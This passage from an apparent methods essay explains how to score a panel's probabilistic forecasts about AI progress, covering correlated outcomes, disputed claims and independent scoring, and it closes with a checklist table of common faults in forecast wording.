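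These figures depend on the statements being independent, and statements about AI seldom are. A breakthrough in automated research could raise benchmark scores, company revenues and electricity demand together. Suppose the twenty statements form four groups of five, and the statements in each group always come true or fail together. Nine or more statements then come true whenever at least two groups do, which happens 18% of the time even if every stated probability is correct. If all twenty come true or fail together, the figure is 20%.

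The panel can reduce the problem by forecasting more kinds of outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about data-centre capacity and the share of new technology jobs that go to beginners, as well as test scores. The statements can also have different probabilities, because the panel can compare the sum of those probabilities with the number of events that happened. But a boom or crash in AI investment would still affect many of the answers, so a reviewer should report how many separate developments produced the results.

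Vague claims also weaken the test, because they give the scorer a choice. Suppose seven of the twenty statements clearly come true and two more are disputed. If the scorer counts the disputed two as false, the total is seven, and a well-calibrated panel would see that many or more come true about 9% of the time. If the scorer counts them as true, the total is nine and the probability falls to 1%. The judgment of the panel then depends on how two badly worded statements are read, so people who don't work for the panel should do the scoring, using rules the panel published with its forecasts.

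### A checklist of common faults

An editor can find most of these faults by reading the draft. The last two require the survey results or the members' private estimates.

| Fault | How it shows in a text |
|---|---|
| A probability word without a definition | "Plausible", "potentially" or "cannot be ruled out", with no number nearby |
| No threshold | "Dramatic", "rapid" or "significant", with no amount or multiple |
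| No baseline | "Twice as fast", with no earlier period for comparison |
| No deadline | "Could accelerate" or "in the coming years" |
| A measurement mixed with a forecast | One phrase, such as "is potentially accelerating", for both the past and the future |
| Pace confused with cause | "AI has doubled the pace of progress", where the source measured the pace and only guessed at the cause |
| Stacked hedges | "We believe it is likely" or "may possibly" |
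| Confidence used as probability | "We have low confidence that progress will accelerate", where the authors mean that it probably won't |
| A range without an explanation | "8–20%", with no indication of whose estimates it covers |
| Nobody to settle the claim | A quantity that no one publishes, or a panel of judges that no one has appointed |
| No review date | A probability with no date of estimation and no event that would change it |
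| A lost condition | A figure in the text that matches the source only when the source's "if" is restored |
| Wording weaker than belief | "Not yet by a factor of 2" in public, and "plausible" that it exceeds two in private |
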